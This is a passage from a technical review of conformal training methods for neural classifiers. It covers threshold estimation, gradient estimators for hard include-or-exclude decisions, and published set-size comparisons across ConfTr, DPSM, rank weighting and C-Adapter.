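With 50 calibration examples, the average miss rate is twice the target. The network may train for sets that miss one true label in a thousand at one update and one in seventeen at the next. In 61% of mini-batches, none of the 50 examples belongs to the lowest-scoring 1%, so τ is too high and the examples that should determine it are absent. With 250 calibration examples, this happens in 8% of mini-batches.

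Stutz and colleagues saw training break down with small mini-batches. On MNIST at α = 0.01, without a classification loss, mini-batches of 500 gave average set sizes of 2.17 or 2.18 labels at all three learning rates they tried. With mini-batches of 100, the average was between 7.32 and 9.66 out of ten possible labels, and accuracy fell to between 11% and 22%, compared with about 10% for guessing. They suspect that the 50 calibration examples in each mini-batch of 100 are too few for this α.

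Their other results suggest that this can't fully explain the failures. The same search over settings picked mini-batches of 100 for Fashion-MNIST, EMNIST and CIFAR-100, also at α = 0.01, and for MNIST once the loss included the classification term. Training also collapsed in a case where τ should have been easy to estimate. With mini-batches of 500 and α = 0.1, the threshold is around the 25th-lowest of 250 scores, yet the trained MNIST model reached only 13% accuracy and its sets averaged 8.07 labels. Stutz and colleagues had tuned the other settings for α = 0.01 and say that higher values need fresh tuning. Training can therefore fail because the threshold is noisy or because the other settings don't suit the chosen α.

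Where small mini-batches work, larger ones help little. Noorani and colleagues trained ConfTr on Fashion-MNIST with mini-batches of 100 and 500, and the prediction sets averaged 3.13 and 3.05 labels, a difference well within the spread between runs. This fits their claim that ConfTr wastes most of the additional examples, although a larger mini-batch also means fewer updates per epoch, which could hide some of the benefit.

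### Learning the threshold across mini-batches

ConfTr estimates τ from scratch at every update. *Direct Prediction Set Minimization via Bilevel Conformal Classifier Training* (Shi, Shahrokhi and colleagues, 2025) instead keeps τ as a single number that training adjusts gradually. Its method, DPSM, solves a two-level problem. The upper level trains the network to minimise cross-entropy plus λ times the average soft size, and the lower level requires τ to be the α-quantile of the true labels' scores on the training data.

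The lower level is also a minimisation, because a quantile minimises the average pinball loss. With scores where higher means a better fit, the loss for one example is

- (1 − α) × (τ − score), if the true label's score is below τ
- α × (score − τ), otherwise

At α = 0.1, a miss by a given distance costs nine times as much as clearing the threshold by that distance. When τ rises slightly, the average loss changes at the rate

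(share of true labels below τ) − α

The gradient is zero exactly when a share α of true labels score below τ, meaning τ is the α-quantile of their scores. Gradient descent on τ therefore only requires counting misses, not sorting scores.

Before training, DPSM splits the training data into two halves. Each update then works as follows:

1. Draw one mini-batch from each half.
2. On the first mini-batch, compute the gradient of the cross-entropy with respect to the network, and the gradient of the pinball loss with respect to τ.
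3. On the second mini-batch, compute the gradient of the soft size with respect to the network, using the current τ as a constant.
4. Update the network with the two network gradients, the second multiplied by λ.
5. Update τ by subtracting γ × (share of misses − α), where γ is a separate learning rate.

This should suit small mini-batches better than a fresh quantile does. With α = 0.01 and 50 examples, a mini-batch without a miss raises τ by 0.01γ, one with a single miss lowers it by 0.01γ, and one with two misses lowers it by 0.03γ. A single mini-batch gives little information about the 1% quantile, but over many updates these changes cancel only when the miss rate is 1%. The drawback is a delay, since τ partly reflects the network as it was some updates ago. A higher γ shortens the delay but makes τ noisier. The benefit at α = 0.01 is still a prediction, because Shi and colleagues ran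 their experiments at α = 0.1.

### What the error bounds cover

For a given network, Shi and colleagues compare the average soft size under the threshold used in training with the same average under the true τ. They prove that when the threshold comes from mini-batches of size s, the gap between these two losses is at least of order 1/s and at most of order 1/√s, ignoring logarithmic factors. For DPSM with n training examples, the gap is at most of order 1/√n. They trained one network on CIFAR-100 with n = 45,000 and s = 64, so 1/s is about 0.016 and 1/√n is about 0.005. These figures are only indicative because the bounds contain unknown constants.

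The 1/s comes mainly from the curvature of the soft size as a function of τ. Thresholds from different mini-batches scatter around their mean with a variance of order 1/s. Because of the curvature, the average soft size over these thresholds differs from the soft size at the mean threshold by an amount proportional to this variance. Rounding the position in the sorted scores to a whole number also shifts the mean threshold by an amount of order 1/s.

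The lower bound for mini-batch thresholds depends on several assumptions:

- The sorted scores rise at a rate with fixed upper and lower limits, so they have no plateaus or sudden jumps.
- The soft size is strongly concave in the threshold near the mean mini-batch threshold.
- (1 − α)(s + 1) is not a whole number, and rounding it up adds at least an amount of order 1/s.
- s is at most √n.

Shi and colleagues support the first two with plots for CIFAR-100. The last excludes some practical cases. For example, Stutz and colleagues trained their MNIST models on 55,000 examples, and a mini-batch of 500 has 250 calibration examples. The square root of 55,000 is about 235, so 1/s is smaller than 1/√n and the theory gives DPSM no advantage.

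DPSM's own bound needs only the first assumption about the scores, but it also assumes that τ minimises the pinball loss exactly. Whether the algorithm reaches this minimum is an open question. The pinball loss has a kink at every score and may have an interval of minimisers, and Shi and colleagues know of no convergence proof for such a problem. In training on CIFAR-100, τ was further from the quantile of the full training set than ConfTr's threshold for the first 25 epochs, but it settled close to that quantile after about epoch 35.

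Both bounds also apply to the value of the loss, but training uses its gradient. Two losses can have similar values everywhere and still have different gradients, so a more accurate value doesn't guarantee a more accurate gradient.

### What DPSM's update leaves out

DPSM holds τ fixed when it computes the gradient of the soft size, so it keeps only the first term of the formula at the start of this section. This avoids ConfTr's noisy estimate of the gradient of τ, which appears only in the dropped term. But even if τ were exactly right at every step, the network's updates would not follow the gradient of the two-level objective, and the point they converge to would not generally be its minimum.

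The missing term rewards the network for raising the probabilities of true labels at the threshold. Cross-entropy partly compensates by pushing up the probability of every true label, and it also penalises confident wrong answers. But the strength of its push depends on neither α nor τ. If a true label at the threshold has probability 0.1, its logit gets a push of 0.9. A true label far below the threshold, with probability 0.001, gets a push of 0.999, although raising its probability slightly would not change τ.

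Shi and colleagues also describe a version of the problem that would partly restore the link between the threshold τ and the network. It adds a penalty for the amount by which the pinball loss exceeds its minimum. That loss contains the true labels' scores, so its gradient would reach the network as well as τ. The algorithm they run omits this penalty to keep the updates simple.

DPSM nevertheless produced sets about 20% smaller on average than the best earlier method it was compared with, so training can work well when the threshold tracks the network, even if the threshold's gradient is left out. It is unclear how much including that gradient would help, because neither Noorani and colleagues nor Shi and colleagues ran the same method with and without it. The two approaches can be combined, since VR-ConfTr's update accepts any estimate of τ. Comparing DPSM alone with a version that adds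 VR-ConfTr's averaged gradient would measure how much the gradient of the threshold helps.

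## What are the alternatives to smoothing the include-or-exclude decision?

Conformal training needs a gradient for the decision to include or exclude each label, as well as one for τ. The gradient of a hard step is zero almost everywhere, so ConfTr replaces the step with a sigmoid. The same problem arises when differentiating other programs that make yes-or-no decisions, such as simulations where a person either catches a disease or doesn't, and researchers have developed several other solutions. Some losses also avoid the decision entirely.

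### Getting a gradient from a hard decision

A sigmoid relaxation replaces the step with a smooth curve and differentiates that curve exactly. In *Automatic Differentiation of Agent-Based Models*, Quera-Bofarull, Bishop and colleagues (2025) describe two other curves that can replace the step: the cumulative Gaussian and a straight ramp between two flat parts. The ramp has zero gradient beyond its ends. For any curve, they advise matching the width to the range over which the input typically varies.

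The straight-through estimator uses the hard decision to compute the loss but the slope of a soft one to compute the gradient. *SoftJAX & SoftTorch* (Paulus, Geist and colleagues, 2026) traces the idea to Rosenblatt's 1957 work on single-layer networks. Its modern form dates from a 2013 paper by Bengio and colleagues.

Other methods make the decision random. If a label enters the set with probability c_k, the average loss over many random sets changes smoothly with c_k, even though each set either includes or excludes the label. The score-function estimator, which Williams introduced in 1992 as REINFORCE, estimates the gradient of this average loss by sampling a set, computing its loss and multiplying that loss by the gradient of the set's log-probability. Gradient descent then makes sets with high losses less likely. Subtracting a baseline, such as the average loss, from each loss makes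 the estimate less noisy and keeps it correct on average.

Gumbel-softmax, which two groups published in 2017, handles a choice among several options. Adding Gumbel noise to each option's log-probability and taking the option with the highest total selects each option with its original probability. Gumbel-softmax replaces the selection of the highest total with a softmax, which gives each option a share between 0 and 1. The softmax has its own temperature, and at a low temperature one option's share is close to 1.

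Perturbed optimisers add noise to the scores, solve the hard problem for each noisy copy and average the answers. For a single label and logistic noise of scale T, the expected answer is exactly the sigmoid σ((s_k − τ)/T). ConfTr uses this sigmoid as its inclusion value, so it computes the average perturbed decision without sampling noise.

Smooth sorting helps with τ but not with the decision to include or exclude a label. Hard sorting multiplies the list of scores by a matrix of zeros and ones. Paulus and colleagues describe one smooth version that allows fractions in the matrix, as long as each row and column adds up to 1.

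| Method | Bias | Sampling noise | Extra computation |
|---|---|---|---|
| Sigmoid relaxation | Exact for the soft loss, which differs from the hard loss | None | Very little |
| Straight-through | None if the loss is linear in the decisions, otherwise possibly large | None with a fixed threshold, low with random decisions | Very little |
| REINFORCE | None for the average over random decisions | High without a good baseline | One loss value per sample |
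| Gumbel-softmax | Usually falls with its temperature | Rises as its temperature falls | One forward and backward pass per sample |
| Perturbed optimiser | None for the average over noisy scores | Falls with the number of samples | One hard solution per sample |
| Smooth sorting | Exact for the soft order, which differs from the hard order | None | Up to n² matrix entries for n scores |

The bias of the straight-through estimator depends on the loss. The correct gradient depends on how much the loss changes when a decision flips. *Categorical Reparameterization with Denoising Diffusion models* (2026) explains that the estimator predicts this change from the slope of the loss at the current decision. The prediction is exact when the loss is linear.

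With other losses, even the sign of the estimated gradient can be wrong. *AAC* (2026) gives an example with two options, whose values are 2 and −1 and whose weights are p and 1 − p. The objective is the absolute value of their weighted average, |3p − 1|, which has slope 3 at p = 0.4. The hard decision picks the likelier option, whose value is −1. The absolute value function has slope −1 there, so the estimator returns −1 × 3 = −3.

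Lowering the temperature of Gumbel-softmax reduces bias but adds noise. Quera-Bofarull and co-workers used it to estimate how the final position of a random walk depends on the chance of stepping up. At a temperature of 0.1, the estimates were close to the truth on average but varied enormously. At 1.0 they varied little, but their average moved away from the truth as the walk got longer. *Soft-Di[M]O* (2025) argues that when Gumbel-softmax is combined with the straight-through trick, some bias remains at any temperature. The random walk wouldn't reveal this bias, because its final position is a sum of steps and so has the same slope for hard and soft steps.

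It is unclear how much bias matters in practice. *Exact Discrete Stochastic Simulation with Deep-Learning-Scale Gradient Optimization* (2026) argues that training needs only a useful direction, not an unbiased gradient. In *Beyond ReinMax*, Wang and Bui (2026) compared estimators on networks that compress images of digits into a few discrete variables and then reconstruct the images. One estimator, ReinMax, averages the slopes of the loss at two options instead of using only one. It is less biased than straight-through but noisier, with a standard deviation of 7.4 in one test, against 2.7 for straight-through. ReinMax still trained better in all six configurations, so the lower bias outweighed the noise. A less noisy and slightly more biased variant did best in the two configurations with the most options per variable, but took about three times as long to run. Wang and Bui conclude that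 low noise matters more in large problems.

### Set size is a sum, so sampling only adds noise

ConfTr could sample hard sets during training instead of adding up inclusion values. If it includes each label with probability c_k, the average size of the sampled sets is the sum of these probabilities, which is the soft size. In the five-label example at T = 0.05, this average is 2.60, although the hard set at the threshold has two labels. Sampling therefore adds noise without bringing the objective closer to the hard size. If labels are included independently, the size of one sampled set has a standard deviation of 0.73.

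Sampling adds more noise to the gradient. The derivative of the soft size with respect to the score of the label at 0.10 is 4.8. A REINFORCE estimate from one sampled set also averages 4.8, but its standard deviation is 28. Subtracting a baseline of 2.60 reduces the standard deviation to 5.7. Even with the baseline, it would take about 140 samples per input to bring the standard error down to a tenth of the gradient. The sigmoid formula gives the gradient exactly.

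The straight-through estimator gives the same gradient as the sigmoid when the loss has no target size, because each included label adds 1 to the size of any set. The two differ once the loss has a target size κ. With κ = 1, an input whose hard set already contains only one label can still add to ConfTr's loss if its soft size exceeds 1. With the straight-through estimator, that input would add nothing, so training would stop pushing down labels just below the threshold.

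With a target size, the size loss computed from the soft size can also differ from the average size loss over sampled sets. Suppose the target is 1 and two labels have inclusion values of 0.5 each. Their combined soft size is 1, so the size loss is zero. But if the labels are sampled independently, a quarter of the sets contain both and exceed the target.

### Singletons need a different formula

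A system that defers on every larger set acts alone only on singletons, so a designer might want to train for those directly. Whether a set is a singleton isn't a sum over labels. If labels enter independently,

chance of a singleton = the sum over labels k of c_k × the product of (1 − c_j) over all other labels j

In the five-label example at T = 0.05, nearly all of this chance comes from drawing a set that contains only the top label, which has probability 1.00 × 0.07 × 0.60 × 0.83 × 0.90, or about 0.03.

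Soft size is a poor substitute for the chance of a singleton. One label with an inclusion value of 1 has a soft size of 1, and so do ten labels with values of 0.1 each, but the chance of a singleton is 100% in the first case and 39% in the second.

The two objectives also distribute their gradients differently across labels. Training must remove the label at 0.25 to turn the example's hard set into a singleton. With τ fixed, this label receives 12% of the gradient of the soft size but 58% of the gradient of the singleton chance.

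The disadvantage is that the chance of a singleton set can be tiny. At T = 0.01 it is about 0.000002, and its slope for the label at 0.25 shrinks from 0.58 to 0.0002. Taking its logarithm restores a usable gradient. Paulus and colleagues offer a geometric mean in place of such products, likewise because it scales better for gradients.

In a real THR set, a label is included only if every more probable label is too. Sampling labels independently can break this rule, for example by including the labels at 0.60 and 0.10 but not the one at 0.25. Adding the same draw of logistic noise, with scale T, to τ for all labels preserves the order. Each label still enters with probability c_k, so the average size is still 2.60. But a singleton now requires only that the top label is in and the next one is out, which has probability 1.00 − 0.93 = 0.07. This probability is more than twice the figure for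 independent labels, and almost all of its gradient goes to the label at 0.25.

The straight-through estimator can fail completely when training for singletons. Paulus and co-workers warn that when a loss multiplies several straight-through decisions, a hard zero in one factor makes the gradients of the others zero. If the hard set has two labels, both still receive a gradient, because removing either one leaves a singleton. If it has three or more, removing one label doesn't leave a singleton, so every gradient is zero. Paulus and co-workers fix this by applying the estimator once to the whole product, using the product's hard value in the loss and its soft version in the gradient.

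Sampling isn't necessary for either objective, because both formulas take little computation even with hundreds of labels. It becomes useful when the loss has no formula, for example when it depends on what a person decides after seeing the set. *Unbiased Single-Queried Gradient for Combinatorial Objective* (2026) notes that straight-through bias is especially problematic when the objective exists only for discrete outputs. Human review is such a case, because a person can review a set of two or three labels but not a set of 2.60 labels. REINFORCE needs only the loss for the sets that people saw. *GradInf* (2026) derives a version that uses a second sample to set the baseline.

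### Why the soft size stays above the hard size

Jia and colleagues found that the soft size stayed far above the hard size on CIFAR-100. A likely reason is that they trained ConfTr on probabilities rather than log-probabilities. A probability can't fall below zero, so an excluded label's inclusion value can't fall below σ(−τ/T), however good the classifier becomes.

With many classes, these minimum values add up. Suppose there are 100 classes and τ and T are both 0.05. Three labels with probabilities of 0.60, 0.25 and 0.12 form the hard set, and the other 97 share the remaining 0.03 equally. Each of the 97 has an inclusion value of 0.27, and the soft size is 29.0. With log-probabilities and T = 1, each of the 97 has an inclusion value of about 0.006, and the soft size is 3.1.

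The excess affects the gradient less than it affects the loss, because changing a logit barely moves a probability close to zero. With τ fixed and scores on the probability scale, the derivative of the soft size in this example is 0.31 with respect to the logit of the label with probability 0.12. It is only 0.001 for each of the 97 excluded labels, or 0.10 for all of them together. The size penalty therefore still pushes down hardest on a label in the hard set.

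A large gap can also slow training in another way. When training minimizes the logarithm of the size loss, the gradient is that of the size loss divided by the size loss itself. In this example, with κ = 1, the size loss is 28 instead of about 2, so the steps are much smaller unless the learning rate compensates.

Jia and co-workers suggest that the soft approximation may explain why ConfTr's final sets were larger than their own method's. Repeating the ConfTr runs with log-probabilities, or at several temperatures, would test this more directly.

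### Weighting cross-entropy by rank

Rank-weighted cross-entropy needs no inclusion decision. For each training example, it multiplies the cross-entropy, −log p, by the true label's rank R, where p is the true label's probability and R is the number of labels with a probability of at least p. The most probable label therefore has rank 1. Because the rank changes in jumps, the method treats it as a fixed weight and differentiates only the cross-entropy. It doesn't use τ, α or T, and it doesn't split the mini-batch.

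The table shows the loss in the five-label example for each possible true label. The last column shows how strongly the loss pushes up the true label's logit.

| Probability of the true label | Rank | Cross-entropy | Weighted loss | Push on the logit |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.60 | 1 | 0.51 | 0.51 | 0.40 |
| 0.25 | 2 | 1.39 | 2.77 | 1.50 |
| 0.10 | 3 | 2.30 | 6.91 | 2.70 |
| 0.04 | 4 | 3.22 | 12.88 | 3.84 |
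| 0.01 | 5 | 4.61 | 23.03 | 4.95 |

Under ordinary cross-entropy, the push would never exceed 1. With 100 classes, the weight can reach 100.

The theoretical case for the loss rests on a bound that Jia and colleagues prove for K classes and n calibration examples:

average set size ≤ average rank + K × (1 − α + 1/(n + 1))

The proof uses the fact that THR, APS and their variants add labels in order of probability. A set that misses the true label contains only labels ranked above it, so it has fewer than R labels. A set that contains the true label has at most K labels, and such sets occur at a rate of at most 1 − α + 1/(n + 1). Adding the two cases gives the bound.

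The bound is very loose. For CIFAR-100 at α = 0.1, with the 3,000 calibration examples that Jia and co-workers used, its last term is 90 labels. Even a classifier that always ranks the true label first gets a bound of 91. If the average rank exceeds about 10, the bound exceeds 100, the number of classes. Jia and co-workers acknowledge that the term may be large, but argue that it is constant, so training can reduce only the rank. This is true of the bound, but the actual set size can rise or fall anywhere below it.

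Average rank and average size can differ widely, because rank compares labels within one input, while the threshold τ is the same for all inputs. Suppose the true label always ranks first among 100 classes. On 80% of inputs, it has a probability of 0.40, and 20 other labels have 0.03 each. On the other 20%, it has about 0.02, and every other label has about 0.01. At α = 0.1, τ is about 0.02, so the first group of inputs gets 21 labels each. The average set has about 17 labels, although the average rank is 1. The cross-entropy factor makes such cases less likely, since it raises the true label's probability even when the label already ranks first.

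The link between the loss and the rank is more secure. If the true label has probability p and rank R, at least R labels have a probability of p or more, so R × p is at most 1. Since 1 − p ≤ −log p, this gives R − 1 ≤ R(1 − p) ≤ −R log p, and the average rank minus 1 is therefore at most the average weighted loss. For losses other than cross-entropy, the theorem adds a condition on how rank and loss vary together, which Jia and co-workers checked during training on CIFAR-100. Multiplying out this condition gives the theorem's conclusion, which always holds for cross-entropy, so the check could not have failed with that loss.

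In experiments on CIFAR-100, the weighted loss plus 1 stayed slightly above the average set size, and the two curves nearly met after about epoch 40. The bound doesn't explain this closeness, since it allows about 90 more labels. Training was initially less smooth than with ConfTr, and one network's loss had several sharp peaks in the first 25 epochs.

If rank weighting outperformed ConfTr, that would not show that the sigmoid was at fault, because rank weighting also removes the noisy mini-batch threshold and directly pushes up every true label's score. It pushes hardest on many of the examples whose true labels score far below τ, which can have the least effect on training in ConfTr. This could reduce misses on difficult inputs, but it also gives mislabeled training examples a lot of influence.

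### Tighter bounds on the remaining uncertainty

Correia and colleagues keep the inclusion decision but change how the loss is computed from the resulting set. Their losses, like ConfTr's size loss, are upper bounds on the conditional entropy H(Y|X). They make these losses differentiable in the same way as ConfTr, so they still use soft inclusion values and a mini-batch threshold.

The simplest of these losses, the Fano bound, treats all labels in a set as equally likely. An example contributes the logarithm of the set size if its set contains the true label, and the logarithm of the number of excluded labels if it doesn't. ConfTr's size loss is a looser version. It replaces the number of excluded labels with the total number of labels, and uses the logarithm of the average instead of the average of the logarithms.

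Replacing the average in this way removes a preference for uneven set sizes. Suppose every set contains the true label. If half the sets have one label and half have nine, the average logarithm of the set size is 1.10. If every set has five, it is 1.61. ConfTr's loss with κ = 0 is 1.61 in both cases, so only the Fano bound is lower for the uneven sets.

The model-based Fano bound replaces the assumption of equal likelihood with the classifier's probabilities, rescaled within the set or outside it. In the five-label example, the hard set has a total probability of 0.85. If the true label is the one with probability 0.60, the loss is −log(0.60/0.85) = 0.35, while cross-entropy is 0.51. If it is the excluded label with probability 0.10, the loss is −log(0.10/0.15) = 0.41, while cross-entropy is 2.30. The bound therefore penalizes a missed label much less than cross-entropy does.

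The third bound comes from the data processing inequality, which implies that two distributions can't become easier to tell apart when one looks only at whether the set contains the label. Let q be the probability that the classifier gives to its own set, averaged over inputs. With many calibration examples, the bound is approximately

cross-entropy − [(1 − α) log((1 − α)/q) + α log(α/(1 − q))]

The term in square brackets is zero when q equals the coverage target and positive otherwise, so the bound is never above the cross-entropy. If α = 0.1 and the classifier gives its sets 99% of the probability, the bound is 0.14 lower. Subtracting the term removes a penalty for overconfidence about the set as a whole. Correcting this overconfidence during training is less important because recalibration sets the coverage regardless. Estimating q from a sample gives a biased estimate of its logarithm,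 so Correia and co-workers derive a safety margin to keep the bound valid.

They trained networks from scratch with all three bounds and with ConfTr. On CIFAR-10 and CIFAR-100, the simple Fano bound and ConfTr, with or without its classification loss, did worse than the other two bounds. They suspect that the weaker losses give too little signal to train a large network from scratch. The other two bounds include the logarithm of the true label's probability, so they still provide a direct training signal for that label when its inclusion value is nearly flat.

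## How much smaller do the sets become?

In most of these comparisons, a team trains a network with several losses, recalibrates τ on held-out data each time, and measures the average hard set size on test images. Coverage is therefore about the same across the losses in each comparison, so a smaller average can't come from missing more true labels. Compared with plain cross-entropy, the resulting sets range from a third larger to more than 80% smaller.

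### ConfTr against cross-entropy

Stutz and colleagues used five image datasets and α = 0.01. They trained ten models with each method and averaged the results over ten random splits into calibration and test data. The table gives the average number of labels per set.

| Dataset (classes) | THR, cross-entropy | THR, ConfTr, size loss only | THR, ConfTr with classification loss | APS, cross-entropy | APS, ConfTr with classification loss |
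|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| MNIST (10) | 2.23 | 2.18 | 2.11 | 2.50 | 2.14 |
| Fashion-MNIST (10) | 2.05 | 1.69 | 1.67 | 2.36 | 1.72 |
| EMNIST (52) | 2.66 | 2.66 | 2.49 | 4.23 | 2.87 |
| CIFAR-10 (10) | 2.93 | 2.88 | 2.84 | 3.30 | 2.93 |
| CIFAR-100 (100) | 10.63 | 10.78 | 10.44 | 16.62 | 12.73 |

With THR and the classification loss, the reduction ranges from 1.8% (0.19 labels per input) on CIFAR-100 to 18.5% (0.38 labels) on Fashion-MNIST. The size loss alone did not reduce set size on EMNIST and made the CIFAR-100 sets slightly larger.

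The reductions with APS are much bigger, between 11% and 32%, but APS also starts from larger sets. On CIFAR-100, ConfTr cut the average APS set size from 16.62 to 12.73, while switching to THR without any retraining would have cut it to 10.63. Someone who only wants small sets would therefore get smaller ones on both CIFAR-100 and EMNIST by changing the rule than by changing the loss. The APS results matter more to people who chose that rule for its more even coverage.

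ConfTr's advantage can carry over to stricter coverage targets. On EMNIST, Stutz and colleagues recalibrated models trained for α = 0.01 to smaller values of α. With THR, ConfTr reduced the average set size from 4.10 to 3.37 labels at α = 0.005, and from 15.73 to 13.65 at α = 0.001. The ConfTr models used only the size loss, which had made no difference at α = 0.01.

Another experiment compares ConfTr with a more ordinary improvement, combining several networks. The THR sets of eighteen CIFAR-10 networks averaged 3.10 labels. A small network that combined their outputs reduced this by 0.70, to 2.40, with normal training. Training the small network with ConfTr instead reduced the average by another 0.05, to 2.35.

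Training for smaller sets can lower accuracy, the share of inputs for which the top label is correct. Stutz and colleagues report that accuracy can be 2–6% lower when ConfTr trains a network from scratch, even as the sets shrink. They take this as evidence that cross-entropy is a poor fit for conformal prediction. The lower accuracy is a drawback for anyone who uses only the top label.

### Results with a less noisy gradient

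Noorani and colleagues compared cross-entropy, ConfTr and VR-ConfTr, their version of ConfTr with a less noisy threshold gradient. They trained ten models per method on MNIST and five on each of the other datasets, and built all the final sets with THR. Kuzushiji-MNIST contains cursive Japanese characters, and OrganA-MNIST contains slices of abdominal CT scans in 11 classes. They set α to 0.1 on CIFAR-10 and 0.01 on the other datasets. Each cell gives the average set size, followed by the accuracy.

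| Dataset and network | Cross-entropy | ConfTr | VR-ConfTr |
|---|---|---|---|
| MNIST, linear | 4.12 (88.7%) | 3.99 (84.2%) | 3.69 (88.6%) |
| Fashion-MNIST, small network | 3.22 (84.5%) | 3.05 (79.9%) | 2.80 (83.9%) |
| Kuzushiji-MNIST, small network | 4.98 (87.2%) | 4.76 (78.3%) | 4.66 (83.5%) |
| OrganA-MNIST, ResNet-18 | 4.82 (55.2%) | 6.36 (52.6%) | 4.78 (54.7%) |
| CIFAR-10, ResNet-20 | 2.88 (74.3%) | 2.81 (73.3%) | 2.51 (74.2%) |

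VR-ConfTr had the smallest average set size on all five datasets. Its sets were 10–13% smaller than those of cross-entropy on MNIST, Fashion-MNIST and CIFAR-10, with almost no loss of accuracy. On the other two datasets, its advantage over cross-entropy was smaller than the standard deviation between runs. OrganA-MNIST, one of those two, is also a weak test because all three networks were wrong on almost half of the images.

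On Kuzushiji-MNIST, training for smaller sets lowered accuracy substantially but shrank the sets only slightly. ConfTr removed 0.22 labels per set, and accuracy fell by nine percentage points. With a linear model on the same data, VR-ConfTr reduced the average set size from 6.80 to 6.49 labels, but accuracy dropped from 69.5% to 61.2%.

### DPSM and rank weighting

Shi and colleagues, for DPSM, and Jia and colleagues, for rank-weighted cross-entropy, report the largest headline reductions in set size. The two teams share members and used the same datasets, with the same numbers of training, calibration and test images. Both used α = 0.1 and averaged ten runs. Caltech-101 contains photographs of objects in 101 classes, and the iNaturalist subset contains 341 categories of fungi.

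Both teams also tested CUT, a 2022 method by Einbinder and colleagues that discourages overconfidence by pushing the true labels' scores towards a uniform distribution. The table gives average THR set sizes. In cells with two numbers, the first is from Shi and colleagues and the second from Jia and colleagues.

| Dataset and network | Cross-entropy | CUT | ConfTr | DPSM | Rank-weighted |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
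| Caltech-101, ResNet | 1.57 / 1.52 | 1.64 / 1.55 | 1.52 / 1.26 | 0.91 | 0.96 |
| Caltech-101, DenseNet | 3.50 / 3.51 | 1.62 / 1.66 | 4.10 / 3.13 | 0.90 | 0.94 |
| CIFAR-100, ResNet | 3.39 / 3.39 | 3.01 / 2.91 | 3.77 / 3.98 | 2.94 | 2.68 |
| CIFAR-100, DenseNet | 2.59 / 2.59 | 2.27 / 2.07 | 2.28 / 2.19 | 2.17 | 2.04 |
| iNaturalist, ResNet | 99.48 / 98.69 | 73.09 / 73.19 | 76.73 / 76.30 | 70.04 | 69.05 |
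| iNaturalist, DenseNet | 94.58 / 93.18 | 77.13 / 74.11 | 79.93 / 72.25 | 61.22 | 67.17 |

Both new methods beat cross-entropy in all six rows. Shi and colleagues report an average reduction of 20.46% for DPSM against the best earlier method, and Jia and colleagues report 21.38% for rank weighting. Each figure is the average of twelve percentages, six from the rows above with THR and six from the same rows with APS. Caltech-101 accounts for about four fifths of each average. Without it, the average reduction is between 5% and 6% for DPSM and about 6% for rank weighting.

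Some of the individual percentages also depend on which method is used as the baseline. For ResNet on Caltech-101, Shi and colleagues report a 44.5% reduction, which is relative to CUT. ConfTr produced smaller sets than CUT in this case, and the reduction relative to ConfTr is 40%.

Jia and colleagues did not run DPSM as a baseline. In the published averages, DPSM and rank weighting each produce the smaller sets in three of the six rows, so rank weighting's slightly higher headline figure does not make it the better method. Retuning an old method can reduce set size as much as introducing a new one. On CIFAR-100 with DenseNet, CUT's average fell from 2.27 in the earlier paper to 2.07 in the later one, below DPSM's 2.17.

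Percentages are also a poor guide to whether the sets are usable. On iNaturalist with DenseNet, DPSM's sets were 35% smaller than cross-entropy's but still large, at 61 candidate fungi.

### What an average below one means

DPSM's average of 0.90 labels on Caltech-101 needs a closer look. A set that isn't empty contains at least one label, so an average of 0.90 means that at least 10% of the sets are empty. The average also splits into two parts:

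average set size = coverage + average number of wrong labels per set

The average set size equals the coverage plus the average number of wrong labels per set, because the true label adds 1 to the size whenever the set contains it. In this test, the average size and the coverage were both 0.90, so the sets contained almost no wrong labels. About 90% of the inputs got a set with only the correct label, and about 10% got an empty set. The cross-entropy network had the same coverage but averaged 2.60 wrong labels per set.

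The average set size can't be lower than the coverage, which is 0.90 here. The best earlier result with DenseNet was CUT's 1.62, and DPSM reduced it by 44%, the most possible at this coverage. For rank weighting, the averages of 0.94 and 0.96 imply that at least 6% and 4% of the sets, respectively, were empty.

The empty sets arise because α = 0.1 is a loose target for such an accurate network. A THR singleton always contains the top label, so the top label must be correct on at least about 90% of inputs. Recalibration still sets the threshold so that about 10% of the true labels miss it, and here the sets for those inputs are empty. Adding the top label to every empty set would maintain or raise coverage and leave no input without a prediction, but the average set size would worsen from 0.90 to 1.00.

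DPSM still separates right from wrong labels impressively well, but the reason is unclear. Shi and colleagues don't report accuracy, so we can't rule out that the network simply became a better classifier. The DenseNet baseline also looks weak, since replacing it with a ResNet cut the average set size from 3.50 to 1.57 labels under plain cross-entropy. A stricter target, such as α = 0.01, would better show what the new loss adds, because the sets would then probably need more than one label.

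### Changing the scores but not the ranking

*C-Adapter* describes a way to shrink sets with no loss of accuracy. It leaves the trained classifier alone and adds a small layer that adjusts its logits without changing their order. For each input, the layer sorts the logits and replaces the gap between each neighbouring pair with

new gap = √(old gap) × a factor between 0 and 1

The factor is a learned linear function of all the input's logits. The most probable label stays on top, so accuracy can't change, and neither can the rate at which the true label is among the top five. But sets can shrink, because THR applies one threshold to all inputs and the layer changes how scores on different inputs compare. The square root can also widen a small gap, for example from 0.01 to almost 0.1, so the layer can push a long tail of unlikely labels far down.

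The training loss compares two kinds of pairs: an input with its true label, and an input with a random label. It is a smooth count of how often the random pair scores higher. As α goes from 0 to 1, the threshold passes through all the true labels' scores, which gives

average set size over all α = number of classes × chance that a random pair scores at least as high as a true pair

With 100 classes, a 3% chance corresponds to an average of three labels. The loss doesn't require choosing α or computing a threshold from each mini-batch, but it weights coverage targets of 20% or 30%, which few people would use, as heavily as targets of 90% or 95%.

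The experiments covered five classifiers, with ten repeats each. The table gives the averages over the five.

| Dataset and α | THR before | THR after | APS before | APS after |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| ImageNet, 0.1 | 2.29 | 2.23 | 9.08 | 2.75 |
| ImageNet, 0.05 | 4.93 | 4.69 | 19.81 | 5.24 |
| CIFAR-100, 0.1 | 2.37 | 2.25 | 6.01 | 3.22 |
| CIFAR-100, 0.05 | 4.59 | 4.05 | 10.76 | 5.18 |

The adapter made the APS sets on ImageNet, which has 1,000 classes, about 70% smaller. APS adds up probabilities, so it probably benefits most when unlikely labels lose probability. As with ConfTr, though, switching from APS to THR shrinks the sets more, since THR without the adapter gives smaller sets than APS with it in every row. The adapter makes the THR sets 3% to 12% smaller.

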